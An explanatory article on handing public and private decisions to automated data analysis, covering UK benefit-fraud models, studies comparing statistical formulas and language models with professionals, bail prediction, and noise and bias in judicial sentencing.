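# Handing decisions from human judgement to automated data analysis, and who controls the data

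## How an automated decision is made, and what is delegated

An automated decision system is software that turns data about a case into a decision, a recommendation or a score. Courts use such systems to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing, lenders to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and welfare offices to pick out claims that may be wrong. Employers use them to sort applications, and online platforms use them to remove posts. People used to do all this work, and in many places they still do part of it. Delegation means giving part or all of such a decision to a system.

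Using formulas to predict how people will behave is older than the computer. In 1928 the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. He took 21 facts from each man's file, such as his offence and work record, and gave him a point for each fact associated with success on parole. Men with high totals rarely broke parole, while most of those with very low totals did. The Illinois parole board began to receive such predictions in the 1930s. The economist David Durand applied similar methods to consumer loans in 1941. The psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians with formulas in 1954, and two years later Bill Fair and Earl Isaac founded the company, now called FICO, that made credit scoring a business.

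Automated decision systems raise the questions of how much of a decision a person or a machine should make, and who controls the information used to make it, since both work from records that somebody else assembled. In October 2026, for example, the UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most British benefits, issued its first notice requiring banks to flag the accounts of claimants who may have undeclared savings or may have stayed abroad too long. According to DWP's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*, the department gets no access to transactions. An official who opens such a case starts from a flag that a bank raised under criteria that the government set.

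### From past cases to an action

A request for money from DWP shows the whole sequence. People who claim Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance, a repayable sum to live on until the first regular payment. Applicants once had to attend a meeting. After the department opened online applications, it faced a suspected 100,000 fraudulent claims in about eighteen months, as Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, recounts. Since May 2022 a model has scored the requests, and the National Audit Office (2025), in *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error*, set out how. (The office is the UK's public spending watchdog.)

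The department begins with past cases, the training data. Somebody then has to choose a target, the measurable outcome that the system will predict. Here the target is fraud, but the database records only what caseworkers concluded. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the department's own fairness assessment, counts a referral as correct when a caseworker refused the payment, so a false claim that deceives the caseworker is recorded as an honest one.

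Next the developers fit a model: they have a computer search for the combination of facts that best separates the past cases with the target from those without it. In one common form, logistic regression, each fact x in the record gets a weight w, and the system turns the weighted sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

The constant b sets the starting level. Burgess's table was a simpler version that gave every favourable fact one point. Modern classifiers can combine their inputs in far more complex ways, but they produce the same kind of output.

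When a new person applies, the fitted model uses her input record, the data that the system reads about her, to compute a score, usually an estimate of the probability of the target. If the score is below a threshold that the institution has set, the department can approve her request automatically. Above the threshold, payment pauses and the request goes to a caseworker, who reads the evidence and approves or refuses. The caseworker sees no score and does not know that the model sent the case. The department also adds a control group of other requests, so that a referral is not in itself a sign of guilt. The caseworkers' findings then go back into the training data.

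According to the fairness assessment, the model is about three times better at finding fraud risk than random selection, and requests that it flags and staff then approve take a median of one day longer. DWP told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that staff had refused around 7,000 of the flagged requests over three years, which saved less than £5 million. The department paid out 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. A model can be three times better than random selection and still find little fraud, and the comparison doesn't show what share of its flags are correct.

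### Rules, statistical models and language models

Some automated decisions use fixed rules that officials write themselves, rather than a model that learned from data. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, matched its Child Benefit records against airline data to find parents who had been out of the country for more than twelve weeks. Its pilot also checked payroll records, but the rollout in August 2025 dropped that check. As a result, over 8,000 eligible claimants lost their payments without warning, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*. The mistake did great damage, but because the system used fixed rules, investigators could identify the missing check and HMRC could restore it.

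The developers of a statistical model choose the target, the data and the method. Fitting the model to the data then sets the weights, so there is no written rule to point to for a decision. The model can pick up patterns that no official would have thought to write down, including patterns in how officials treated people in the past.

Language models learn from large amounts of text, and can read a case file and write a decision. Officials can instruct them in ordinary words, and the input need not fit a form. There may be no numerical score or explicit threshold, which makes it harder to see where the institution has set the cutoff. In January 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, asked ChatGPT about an insurer's duties towards an autistic child and included the answers in his ruling. He said that he had made the decision himself. Institutions can also combine the three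 methods, using a rule to select cases, a statistical model to rank them and a language model to summarise each file.

### A benefits office with 10,000 claims

Suppose a benefits office has 10,000 claims, of which 400 are overpaid. Its system flags 70% of the overpaid claims and 10% of the correct ones.

| | Overpaid | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 280 | 960 | 1,240 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 8,640 | 8,760 |
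| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,240 flags, 280 are right, or about 23%. The share is low because overpayment is rare, even though the system catches most of the overpaid claims and leaves nine in ten of the correct ones alone. There are 24 correct claims for every overpaid one, so even a small error rate among the correct claims produces more wrong flags than a high success rate among the overpaid claims produces right ones.

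Whether 23% is good depends on the alternative and on what happens after a claim is flagged. If the office checked 1,240 claims at random, it would expect to find about 50 overpayments, so the system finds between five and six times as many with the same number of checks. But 960 people with correct claims have also been flagged, and what happens to them depends on how much of the decision the office has delegated to the system.

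### Four degrees of delegation

Human input into an automated decision can be anything from a full investigation to a click. For most disputes, four degrees of human involvement are therefore more useful than the two categories in Counsel, a magazine for barristers, which separates processes with human input from processes without any.

At the lowest level, advice, the system supplies information and nothing happens until a person decides. The benefits office would give its caseworkers the list of 1,240 claims and let them decide what to do. DWP uses a model in this way to identify child maintenance arrangements at risk of breaking down, so that staff can step in. The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* reports the department's estimate that this keeps an additional 715 cases a month out of arrears. A recruiter at a private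 firm who sees a match score beside each application is also getting advice.

A default recommendation goes further, because the system proposes an outcome that stands unless a person overrides it. The office would stop all 1,240 payments on Friday except those that a caseworker had cleared by then. The number of the 960 correct claimants who kept their money would depend on how carefully the caseworkers reviewed the cases. Kentucky adopted a default like this for bail in 2011, when judges were told to release defendants with low or moderate risk scores unless the judges gave a reason not to. Mortgage lenders have used underwriting software since the 1990s that recommends approval or sends the file to an underwriter.

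Under review on request, the system's decision takes effect and a person looks at it only if someone complains. All 1,240 payments stop. If a third of the 960 claimants whose claims were correct complain and win, 640 people remain wrongly cut off, and the office has no record that these decisions were mistakes. Universal Credit awards work largely like this. Software calculates the monthly payment, for employees partly from the earnings their employers report to HMRC, and claimants who think the amount is wrong have to dispute it. *You reap what you code* (2023), by the charity Child Poverty Action Group, has a chapter on disputes. Many lenders refuse card applications in the same way, and platforms remove posts and hear appeals afterwards.

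If no one reviews an automated decision, it is final in practice. Few people would object to this when, for example, software approves a Universal Credit advance, because the applicant gets what she asked for. Online advertising is a harder case, because software decides who sees a job advert, and a person who never saw it has nothing to appeal against. In law, a decision made without meaningful human involvement counts as solely automated, even if the person affected can request a review afterwards.

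The degree of delegation depends on the procedure rather than the software. HMRC's first rollout came close to review on request, because payments stopped and parents then had to prove they were eligible. When HMRC relaunched the scheme in March 2026, it still matched the same kind of travel data but gave parents a month to prove their eligibility before any suspension. One system can also work at two degrees at once, as the advances model does when it sends risky requests to a caseworker and lets the others through.

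### The Universal Credit review trial

In November 2026 IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the Department for Work and Pensions was testing a machine learning model to choose claims for Targeted Case Review, a programme that began in 2022 and checks existing Universal Credit claims for mistakes. Sarah Healey, the department's permanent secretary, said the model would help officials prioritise cases. A spokesperson promised that staff would always make the decisions on the selected cases.

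That promise covers the payment but not the selection of claims, which has consequences of its own. Once an agent has checked that a claim is in scope and whether the claimant has complex needs, the claimant has two weeks to send in evidence and can lose the payment for missing the deadline. A telephone interview follows. The National Audit Office found that the department already chose claims automatically before the trial, by simple rules or at random. The trial changes the method from rules that officials wrote to a model that learned from data.

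Researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab at York Law School have followed the programme for years. Their report *Millions Reviewed* (September 2026) is on their project page, the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*. IBTimes UK credits the lab with the finding that only 21% of reviews identify an error. DWP's own *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) shows the same share, with 243,600 of 1,149,940 reviews up to March 2025 finding something wrong. The yearly share fell from 32% to 24% to 20% as the programme grew.

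This 21% and the benefits office's 23% measure different things. The department's figure includes underpayments. It also comes from the years before the reported trial, so it is a baseline for the new model, not a measure of its performance. Error is also more common in Universal Credit than in the example. When DWP checked a random sample of cases for its annual statistics, it found that 24% were incorrect. At that rate of error, a system with the benefits office's 70% and 10% would be right in about 69% of its flags.

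Targeted selection in 2024–25 appears to have done slightly worse than chance, at 20% against 24%. The department answers that the random sample counts any error of 10p or more, while the reviews target larger sums. That objection is fair, and the department can test it because it already sends some randomly chosen claims through the same reviews. Comparing those claims with the ones the model chose, and counting errors the same way, would show whether the model selects better than chance.

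There is a serious case for trying a model. Somebody has to choose which claims to check, and better selection would find the same overpayments while troubling fewer people whose claims are correct. The lab worries that a model trained on past cases will trouble the wrong people. There is some support for this in the advances model, which referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although staff refused the two groups' referred requests at equal rates. DWP has promised to retrain it. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) reports interviews with 22 claimants about their experience of a review. Interviews on that scale can reveal kinds of harm, but not how common they are.

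Outsiders have little other information about the model. DWP says that some of its criteria must stay confidential to protect the benefit system. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, what share of the referrals the department had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The minister replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures Spencer had asked for. A model that selects claims for a Targeted Case Review can still lead to a referral indirectly, because an agent who suspects fraud during the review passes the claim to the counter-fraud team.

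## Whether statistical prediction is more accurate than human judgement

The strongest argument for delegation is that formulas predict people's behaviour more accurately than professionals do. Researchers have tested this claim since the 1920s by giving a professional and a formula the same cases and comparing both sets of predictions with what happened.

### Professionals against formulas

Burgess's parole study allowed an early comparison of statistical prediction with human judgement, because three prison psychiatrists also judged the men's chances. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the psychiatrists were slightly better than Burgess's points at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure. The psychiatrists also left a sizeable share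 of cases undecided.

In 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of students' first-year grades with those of an equation that used an aptitude test and the student's high-school record. The counsellors had the same information, plus other test scores, an eight-page form that the student had filled in, and an interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

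Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 studies comparing the two methods. He called a prediction clinical if a person of any profession weighed the facts in their head, and statistical if a fixed rule combined them. In all but one study, the formula did at least as well as the person. Meehl credited the remaining study to the clinicians, but its statistics turned out to be inflated and the correct result was a tie.

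By 1989 there were nearly 100 comparisons, and Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl summarised them in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*. They insisted that a formula must be tested on new cases, since it can fit chance patterns in the cases used to build it. One of their examples came from Lewis Goldberg, who had asked 29 clinicians and trainees to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their results on a personality test. A rule that added three of the test's scores and subtracted two others was right for 70% of 861 patients. The clinicians and trainees averaged 62%, and the best of them reached 67%.

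The largest review is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000). It covers 136 studies, published in English since the 1920s, that predicted health or human behaviour and reported how accurate clinicians and formulas were on the same people. The review excluded studies in which clinicians and formulas had different information, unless one had everything the other had and more. Where one had more, it was always the clinicians. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians in 6% to 16%.

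In Grove and Meehl's version of the count, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 found the two methods roughly equal and 8 favoured the clinicians. They counted a study for either side only if the difference was at least about as large as 60% correct against 50%. The eight studies that favoured the clinicians had nothing obvious in common, and the professionals' experience made little difference.

Nearly half of these studies found formulas and people about equally accurate. Grove and Meehl count these ties in favor of the formula because it is cheaper. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least twelve times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. Lower cost is a good reason to use the formula, but it does not make the formula more accurate. On accuracy alone, the evidence supports a moderate average advantage for formulas, and people do clearly better in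 very few cases.

The advantage can be larger in hiring. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of job applicants and students. The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and often had more information than the formula used. The table gives the average correlation between each method's predictions and what happened, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction.

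| Outcome | Formula | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic achievement | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formula's correlation with job performance, 0.44, is more than 50% higher than that of human judgement. But it still accounts for only about 19% of the variation in performance, against 8% for human judgement. Many of the samples were small, and when Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for overfitting, the formula no longer outperformed human judgement on two of the five outcomes, though it did not do worse on any.

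### Gathering facts and combining them

Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people are good at collecting information and worse at combining it into a decision. In a 1941 study, for example, psychiatric staff rated patients with schizophrenia on 30 points before electroshock therapy. Some of the points were impressionistic, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. A scale that combined the ratings correctly identified 90% of the patients who went on to recover, while the staff's own forecasts identified 52%.

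One reason is inconsistency. A recruiter may care a great deal about work history for one applicant and hardly at all for the next. The lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed in the 1950s, separates this problem from the problem of using the wrong weights. Suppose the best formula for a recruiter's facts has a correlation of 0.44 with job performance. Predictions from her usual weights would have a correlation of 0.85 with the formula's. But she doesn't stick to those weights, so her actual predictions have a correlation of only 0.75 with what they would give. If she has no other insight into the applicants, her accuracy is the product:

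0.44 × 0.85 × 0.75 = 0.28

The values 0.85 and 0.75 are invented, but they show how two fairly modest failings could produce the gap in the table. The full equation has another term for insights that the formula misses, but this term is typically zero or close to it in research that Kuncel and colleagues cite. If the recruiter applied her usual weights every time, her accuracy would rise to 0.37. Researchers have also found that a formula using a real expert's average weights predicts better than the expert does.

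Dawes went further in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), arguing that the exact weights often hardly matter. For example, if two facts on a common scale have a correlation of 0.3 with each other, and the best formula gives one twice the weight of the other, weighting them equally produces scores that still have a correlation of 0.97 with the best formula's scores. An accuracy of 0.44 would fall to about 0.43. The facts do have to be relevant, and the formula has to raise or lower the score correctly for each one. Expert knowledge is most useful for making these choices.

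An institution may not need a complicated model to get much of the benefit of statistical prediction. Claimants and their lawyers can check a table of points by hand, which they can't do with a secret model in which thousands of patterns interact. An office that buys the secret model should be able to say how much more accurate it is than the table.

A common objection is that statistics describe groups, while a judge or doctor has to decide about one person. Grove and Meehl answer with the example of a patient who asks how often an operation succeeds. The patient would not be reassured by a surgeon who said that percentages are irrelevant because every patient is unique. Choosing which group's rate to use is still difficult, because the same person belongs to many groups with different rates, but a professional who relies on experience has to make that choice too.

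A better objection, which Meehl himself described, is that people can notice rare facts that no formula includes. A formula might predict that a man will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. In most of the studies in Grove's review, the clinicians had information that the formula lacked, yet they seldom predicted clearly better than it did. This suggests that such decisive facts are uncommon or that people see them where they don't exist. In either case, a person might still improve on a formula by overriding it in the right cases.

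### The New York bail study

Many of the older comparisons involved a few hundred people at most. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, used 758,027 bail decisions from New York City between 2008 and 2013. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to consider the risk that the defendant would fail to appear in court, so the researchers chose that as the outcome to predict.

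The researchers' model was a large set of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It used the current charge and the defendant's criminal record and age, but not his race. The researchers trained it on some cases and tested it on others. Judges had released about 74% of defendants, and about 15% of those released had missed court. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released had missed court.

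But the researchers could not simply compare the model's errors with the judges', because when a judge jails a man, nobody learns whether he would have come to court. This is called the selective-labels problem. An estimate based on released men with similar records may be wrong, because the judge may have jailed him for a reason that the record leaves out, such as something he said at the hearing. Money also affects whose outcomes are missing. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that when a judge sets bail, the defendant's release also depends on whether he pays it.

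The researchers avoided part of the problem by using differences in leniency between judges. Where cases are assigned more or less at random, lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) reports that the most lenient fifth of the city's judges released defendants at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth.

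Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, of whom 18 miss court, and a strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 miss court. The model ranks the lenient judge's 90 by risk and selects the ten riskiest for jail. The researchers know what all ten did because the lenient judge released them. If six of them missed court, 12 of the remaining 80 did too, which is three fewer than under the strict judge, with the same number of people jailed. The real data gave the same kind of result.

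This method can show what happens when a model jails some of the people whom lenient judges released, but not what would happen if the model released people whom even lenient judges had jailed. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls the method a heuristic and proposes a more formal way to use the differences between judges.

For their main estimates, Kleinberg and colleagues simulated a model that made every release decision. They had to estimate outcomes for jailed defendants whom the model would release, and they checked how the results changed if those defendants were riskier than they appeared from their records. With the same number of people in jail, the model could reduce failures to appear in court, which the paper calls "crime", by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, it could reduce the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% with no increase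 in failures to appear. They also found reductions in every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, and found that these gains were possible while reducing racial disparities.

The words "up to" are important because such data generally give only a range of possible answers when judges see facts that the model does not, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows. To get a single figure, the researcher has to assume that the recorded facts explain everything relevant about who was released, and that every kind of defendant had some chance of release. The evidence that the model ranks defendants well, which comes from comparing lenient and strict judges, is therefore stronger than the simulation's evidence about how many people a city could safely release.

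Benefits offices also have selective labels, because they learn whether a claim is wrong only if someone checks it. But they can check claims at random, as DWP does, whereas a court can't release defendants at random to find out what they do.

A simulation also leaves out the people who would use the system. In New York the judge still decides, and may ignore the recommendation. The tool the city adopted also differs from the model in the study. It scores defendants out of 25 on eight factors, according to *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial*. In April 2019, before the tool was in use, the state passed a law requiring release for almost all misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies, so the researchers had to check whether the predictions still held. They said the predictions held after slight adjustments, but the 41.9% figure is for a court system under the older rules.

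Employers can more easily test a model in use. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* reports a field experiment in which a large company trained an algorithm to choose applicants for software engineering jobs. Candidates whom only the algorithm would have picked were 14% more likely to pass a blind interview and receive an offer than candidates whom only the human screeners would have picked. This is stronger evidence than a simulation because the company interviewed people its staff would have rejected, but it comes from one firm.

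### What judges want and what the data record

A judge who releases a risky defendant may have made a bad prediction, or she may have accepted the risk because he would lose his job if jailed. Researchers who assume that she cared only about missed hearings will count that choice as a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted-payoff bias. They tried to address it by checking their model on other things that judges might care about, including re-arrest, violence and racial disparity, and it did better than the judges on those as well.

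The economist Ashesh Rambachan asked whether any reasonable set of aims could explain a judge's pattern of decisions. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports his estimate that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes about the risk that defendants pose. The figure is a share of judges, not a measure of how much more accurate a model would be. Rambachan warned that replacing judges would not necessarily be better, because that depends on what the system is for.

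These replies work best for bail, where the law has judges decide a narrow question, and much less well for sentencing. Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that a sentence can also depend on remorse, personal blame and what society thinks the offence deserves. A perfect prediction of re-offending would settle only one part of that decision. Anyone who claims that a model sentences better than a judge has to define a good sentence, and that definition can't come from the data.

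Comparisons can also be unfair because outcomes are mismeasured. Courts know fairly reliably who missed a hearing, but arrest records reflect where the police go as well as who commits crimes. If a model is trained to predict re-arrest while a judge tries to predict re-offending, scoring both against arrests favours the model, because it gets credit for predicting police behaviour.

One solution is to use a stricter record. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* trained models on convictions instead of arrests because a conviction requires much stronger evidence. Its developers accept that this misses undetected crimes and those that never lead to a conviction. Choosing a record partly means choosing what to predict, and whoever chooses it also decides what counts as accurate.

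### Good models and disappointing systems

Ludwig and Mullainathan, two of the bail study's researchers, wrote in 2021 that these tools had a poor record in American criminal justice. They cite a review that found the accuracy of 19 risk tools for correctional facilities "moderate at best". In some places, decisions returned to their earlier pattern within a few years of a tool's introduction. In others, the tools did not achieve policymakers' goals, such as having fewer people in jail before trial.

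The best-known disappointment among statistical tools is COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts have used for more than a million defendants. *Psychological AI* notes that it was no more accurate than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of predicting reoffending. But conditions in the original 2018 study helped the workers, who read a short list of relevant facts and learned after each case whether they had been right, feedback that judges rarely get. *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (2020), by Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues, repeated the experiment and found that statistical models had a clearer advantage when people got no such feedback or had to read more information.

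Ludwig and Mullainathan blame the failures of algorithms on bad construction. Developers leave out things that judges care about, treat past decisions as neutral data, or forget that a person will use the result. Ludwig and Mullainathan call algorithms fragile because a few design choices can ruin a tool that would otherwise work, but they think a fragile algorithm is easier to fix than a fallible person. Human predictions leave room for improvement. In the late 1970s, judges in Essex County, New Jersey, recorded how likely they thought 960 defendants were to re-offend, and the correlation between their predictions and what the defendants had done 20 years later was only about 0.2.

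Their reply makes a convincing case that a program can be easier to correct than people. An engineer can change one line of code, while retraining several hundred judges is slow and may not work. But someone has to find the fault first. Ludwig and Mullainathan found no safeguards that would stop an agency from deploying a badly built tool. The agency or its supplier also usually holds the data that would reveal the problem, which gives them a good deal of control over whether anyone can show that the tool fails.

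Ludwig and Mullainathan helped build New York's tool, so they have an interest in the view that better design is the answer. They have also published some of the strongest criticism of the field, and other researchers can test for the faults they describe.

### Outcomes that are hard to predict at all

Sometimes neither a person nor a model can predict very much. Matthew Salganik and colleagues tested the limits in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020). They used the Fragile Families study, which had followed several thousand American children since birth, and gave researchers nearly 13,000 variables about 4,242 families, covering the years up to age nine. The task was to predict six outcomes at age 15:

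- the child's school grades
- the child's grit, meaning perseverance
- whether the family had been evicted
- how much material hardship the family faced
- whether the main caregiver had lost a job
- whether the caregiver had taken part in job training

The organisers released the outcomes for half of the families and kept the rest for testing. They scored the 160 teams on R², which is 0 for guessing the average for everyone and 1 for perfect prediction. The best entries scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression with four variables chosen by a sociologist did almost as well as the winners.

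This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to predict which families will need help, and more complex methods did little to solve it. The results don't show that social workers would do better, because the challenge didn't compare the models with human judgement. Weak predictions can also be useful. An R² of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, close to the formulas' average for job performance in the hiring studies. That much accuracy may be useful to an employer who has to choose somebody, but a welfare office that wants to investigate a family should be much more cautious, because it could leave the family alone.

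Richer or more recent data might do better than surveys taken several years apart, but collecting more data about poor families has drawbacks, and the gain is uncertain. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* similarly notes that algorithms do not necessarily beat people at forecasting in deeply uncertain settings. If neither people nor algorithms can predict an outcome well, an institution can't justify automating the decision on grounds of accuracy. It may still want a formula because formulas are cheap or consistent, or it may conclude that the decision shouldn't depend on a prediction.

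### Language models against professionals

All of these studies predate the current generation of AI. They mostly compared people with formulas that needed a person to turn the case into numbers first. A language model can read case notes itself, so it can be used in place of a professional to gather facts from a file as well as to combine them.

Some of the most direct tests come from medicine. *Superhuman Performance of a Large Language Model on the Reasoning Tasks of a Physician*, by Peter Brodeur, Thomas Buckley and colleagues (2025), compared OpenAI's o1 model with two experienced doctors, using the records of fewer than 80 randomly selected patients from a Boston emergency department. The model and the doctors proposed diagnoses from the same text, and other doctors graded the answers without knowing their source. With only the information available when the patient arrived, o1 gave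 the right diagnosis or one very close to it in about two-thirds of cases, while each doctor did so in about half.

This test was fairer than most because the patients were real, the records were not public, and later examinations usually showed what was wrong. But the doctors worked from text alone, without seeing or questioning the patients, and two doctors are too few to represent the profession. The test also used a model from 2024, and OpenAI has since released much stronger ones.

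Other comparisons have produced larger gaps under less realistic conditions. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Microsoft researchers tested a system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system could ask questions and order tests before giving a diagnosis. It was right about 80% of the time, compared with about 20% for practising doctors. But the doctors had to work without colleagues, books or online searches, and the journal publishes such cases because they are unusual.

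Accuracy is harder to measure in court decisions, because no later event can show whether an appeal was decided correctly. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent supported the lower court's ruling. GPT-4o followed precedent and paid little attention to sympathy, while the judges did the opposite. People will disagree about which approach is better.

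## Consistent treatment and shared errors

The second argument for delegation is that an institution should treat like cases alike, and that software does so more reliably than people. This argument applies even where nobody can show that the software is more accurate. Nobody can prove which sentence is correct for a burglary, for example, but researchers can give the same case to many judges and compare their sentences, which often differ a great deal.

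### Noise among judges

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the argument well known in their book *Noise* (2021). They define noise as unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. Some judges are stricter overall than others. Judges also differ in their patterns, so one may be hard on car thieves and easy on fraudsters while a colleague does the opposite. The same judge may also decide differently on another day. In a talk for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Sunstein said that differences in pattern are the largest source of noise.

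Professionals tend to underestimate noise because they rarely see a colleague decide the same case. Kahneman had an insurance company's underwriters price the same risks, and their prices varied far more than the company's executives had expected.

Many studies of noise in sentencing use short invented cases, and the criminologist Andrzej Uhl doubts that busy judges think hard about them. Uhl and Pickett (2025) avoided this problem in *Noise in judicial decision-making* by using an exam for early-career judges in Poland. Several hundred candidates had 390 minutes to study one detailed case file and sentence the offender, and their careers depended on the result. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, 54% chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. Two random candidates would therefore disagree about the type of sentence roughly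 60% of the time. Experienced judges may vary less.

Real decisions are harder to compare because no two cases are identical. TRAC (2025), a research organisation that analyses American government records, found that one immigration judge in San Francisco had granted asylum in 97.1% of cases over about six years and another in 4.8%. Part of this gap comes from differences in the judges' caseloads, since TRAC also found that results vary with an applicant's nationality and access to a lawyer. The gap in release rates among New York's bail judges is smaller, but it is better evidence of inconsistent treatment because those judges saw similar defendants.

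Ludwig and Mullainathan cite evidence that judges also vary from day to day. Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6% longer after Louisiana State University's football team lost unexpectedly, and the effect was larger among the university's own graduates. Such findings call for caution, because a well-known result that immigration judges refuse more asylum claims on hot days disappeared when the legal scholar Holger Spamann corrected and extended the data in 2022.

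Governments tried to make decisions more consistent long before machine learning. From the 1970s, American sentencing guidelines narrowed judges' choices, but they may simply have moved the discretion to prosecutors, who choose the charge and offer the plea bargain. Software could also move discretion in this way if officials still choose which facts to record.

### Bias, noise and total error

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use a standard formula to combine the two sources of error:

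mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias here means the average error, whether or not prejudice causes it. Noise is the standard deviation of the errors, which measures how widely they spread around that average. Each error equals the bias plus a deviation. Squaring this gives bias² + 2 × bias × deviation + deviation², and the middle term averages zero because the deviations do.

Suppose the correct sentence for an offence is 12 months, and two judges each hear half the cases. One always gives 10 months and the other always gives 16. A system would give everyone 14.

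| | Judges | System |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, in months | 1 | 2 |
| Noise, in months | 3 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | 1 + 9 = 10 | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| Average excess punishment, in months | 2 | 2 |

The system's error is less than half that of the judges, but it makes every sentence too long. Across 100 defendants, the judges exceed the just total by a net 100 months of prison, while the system exceeds it by 200. The formula also counts a sentence that is too short as equally bad as one that is too long by the same amount. Someone who objects only to excessive punishment would rate the judges and the system equally, because half of the judges' defendants serve four extra months and all of the system's serve two, which is 200 extra months in either case.

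Noise harms individuals even though its errors cancel out on average, a point often made in its defence. The man who serves 16 months gains nothing from another man's lighter sentence, and an insurer that charges one customer too much and another too little has made two mistakes.

Researchers can measure noise, the spread of judgements, without knowing the correct answer, but they need that answer to measure bias. An institution can therefore prove that it has become more consistent without becoming more correct. US immigration judges denied 94% of asylum cases in June 2026 (TRAC, 2026), during a two-year period in which 279 judges resigned or were fired. A denial rate that high limits how much judges can disagree, whether or not the denials are correct. When judges deny 94% of claims, two of them chosen at random can disagree about at most 11% of cases, compared with 50% when judges deny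 half of all claims.

The government took two years to replace that many judges. If one system decided asylum claims, whoever controlled its threshold could make a similar change in an afternoon.

### Retired judges and language models

In the most direct recent comparison, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, Gazal Ayal, Elyoseph and Solomon (2026) had 123 retired judges and three language models (GPT, Gemini and Claude) sentence offenders in the same two fictional cases, involving rape and violence. They prompted the models directly, with examples, and with requests for step-by-step reasoning. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did, and all three models came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves did.

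The researchers accept that nobody knows the correct sentence, so they use the judges' average as a benchmark. A model that beats the judges on this test can still be further from the correct sentence, although the researchers argue that it is closer to any plausible one. Suppose the judges' sentences average 60 months with a noise of 12, and a model's average 66 months with a noise of 3. Measured against the judges' average, the judges' error is 12² = 144 and the model's is 6² + 3² = 45. If the correct sentence is 50 months, the judges' error is 10² + 12² = 244 and the model's is 16² + 3² = 265, so the judges do better. If the correct sentence is 70 months, the judges' error is still 244 but the model's is 4² + 3² = 25. We can't tell from the judges' average which case is true.

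The comparison of spreads is stronger evidence, but it also has limits. Retired judges had nothing at stake in a fictional case, which is Uhl's objection to such studies. Running one model many times is also more like asking one judge the same question repeatedly than asking 123 different judges.

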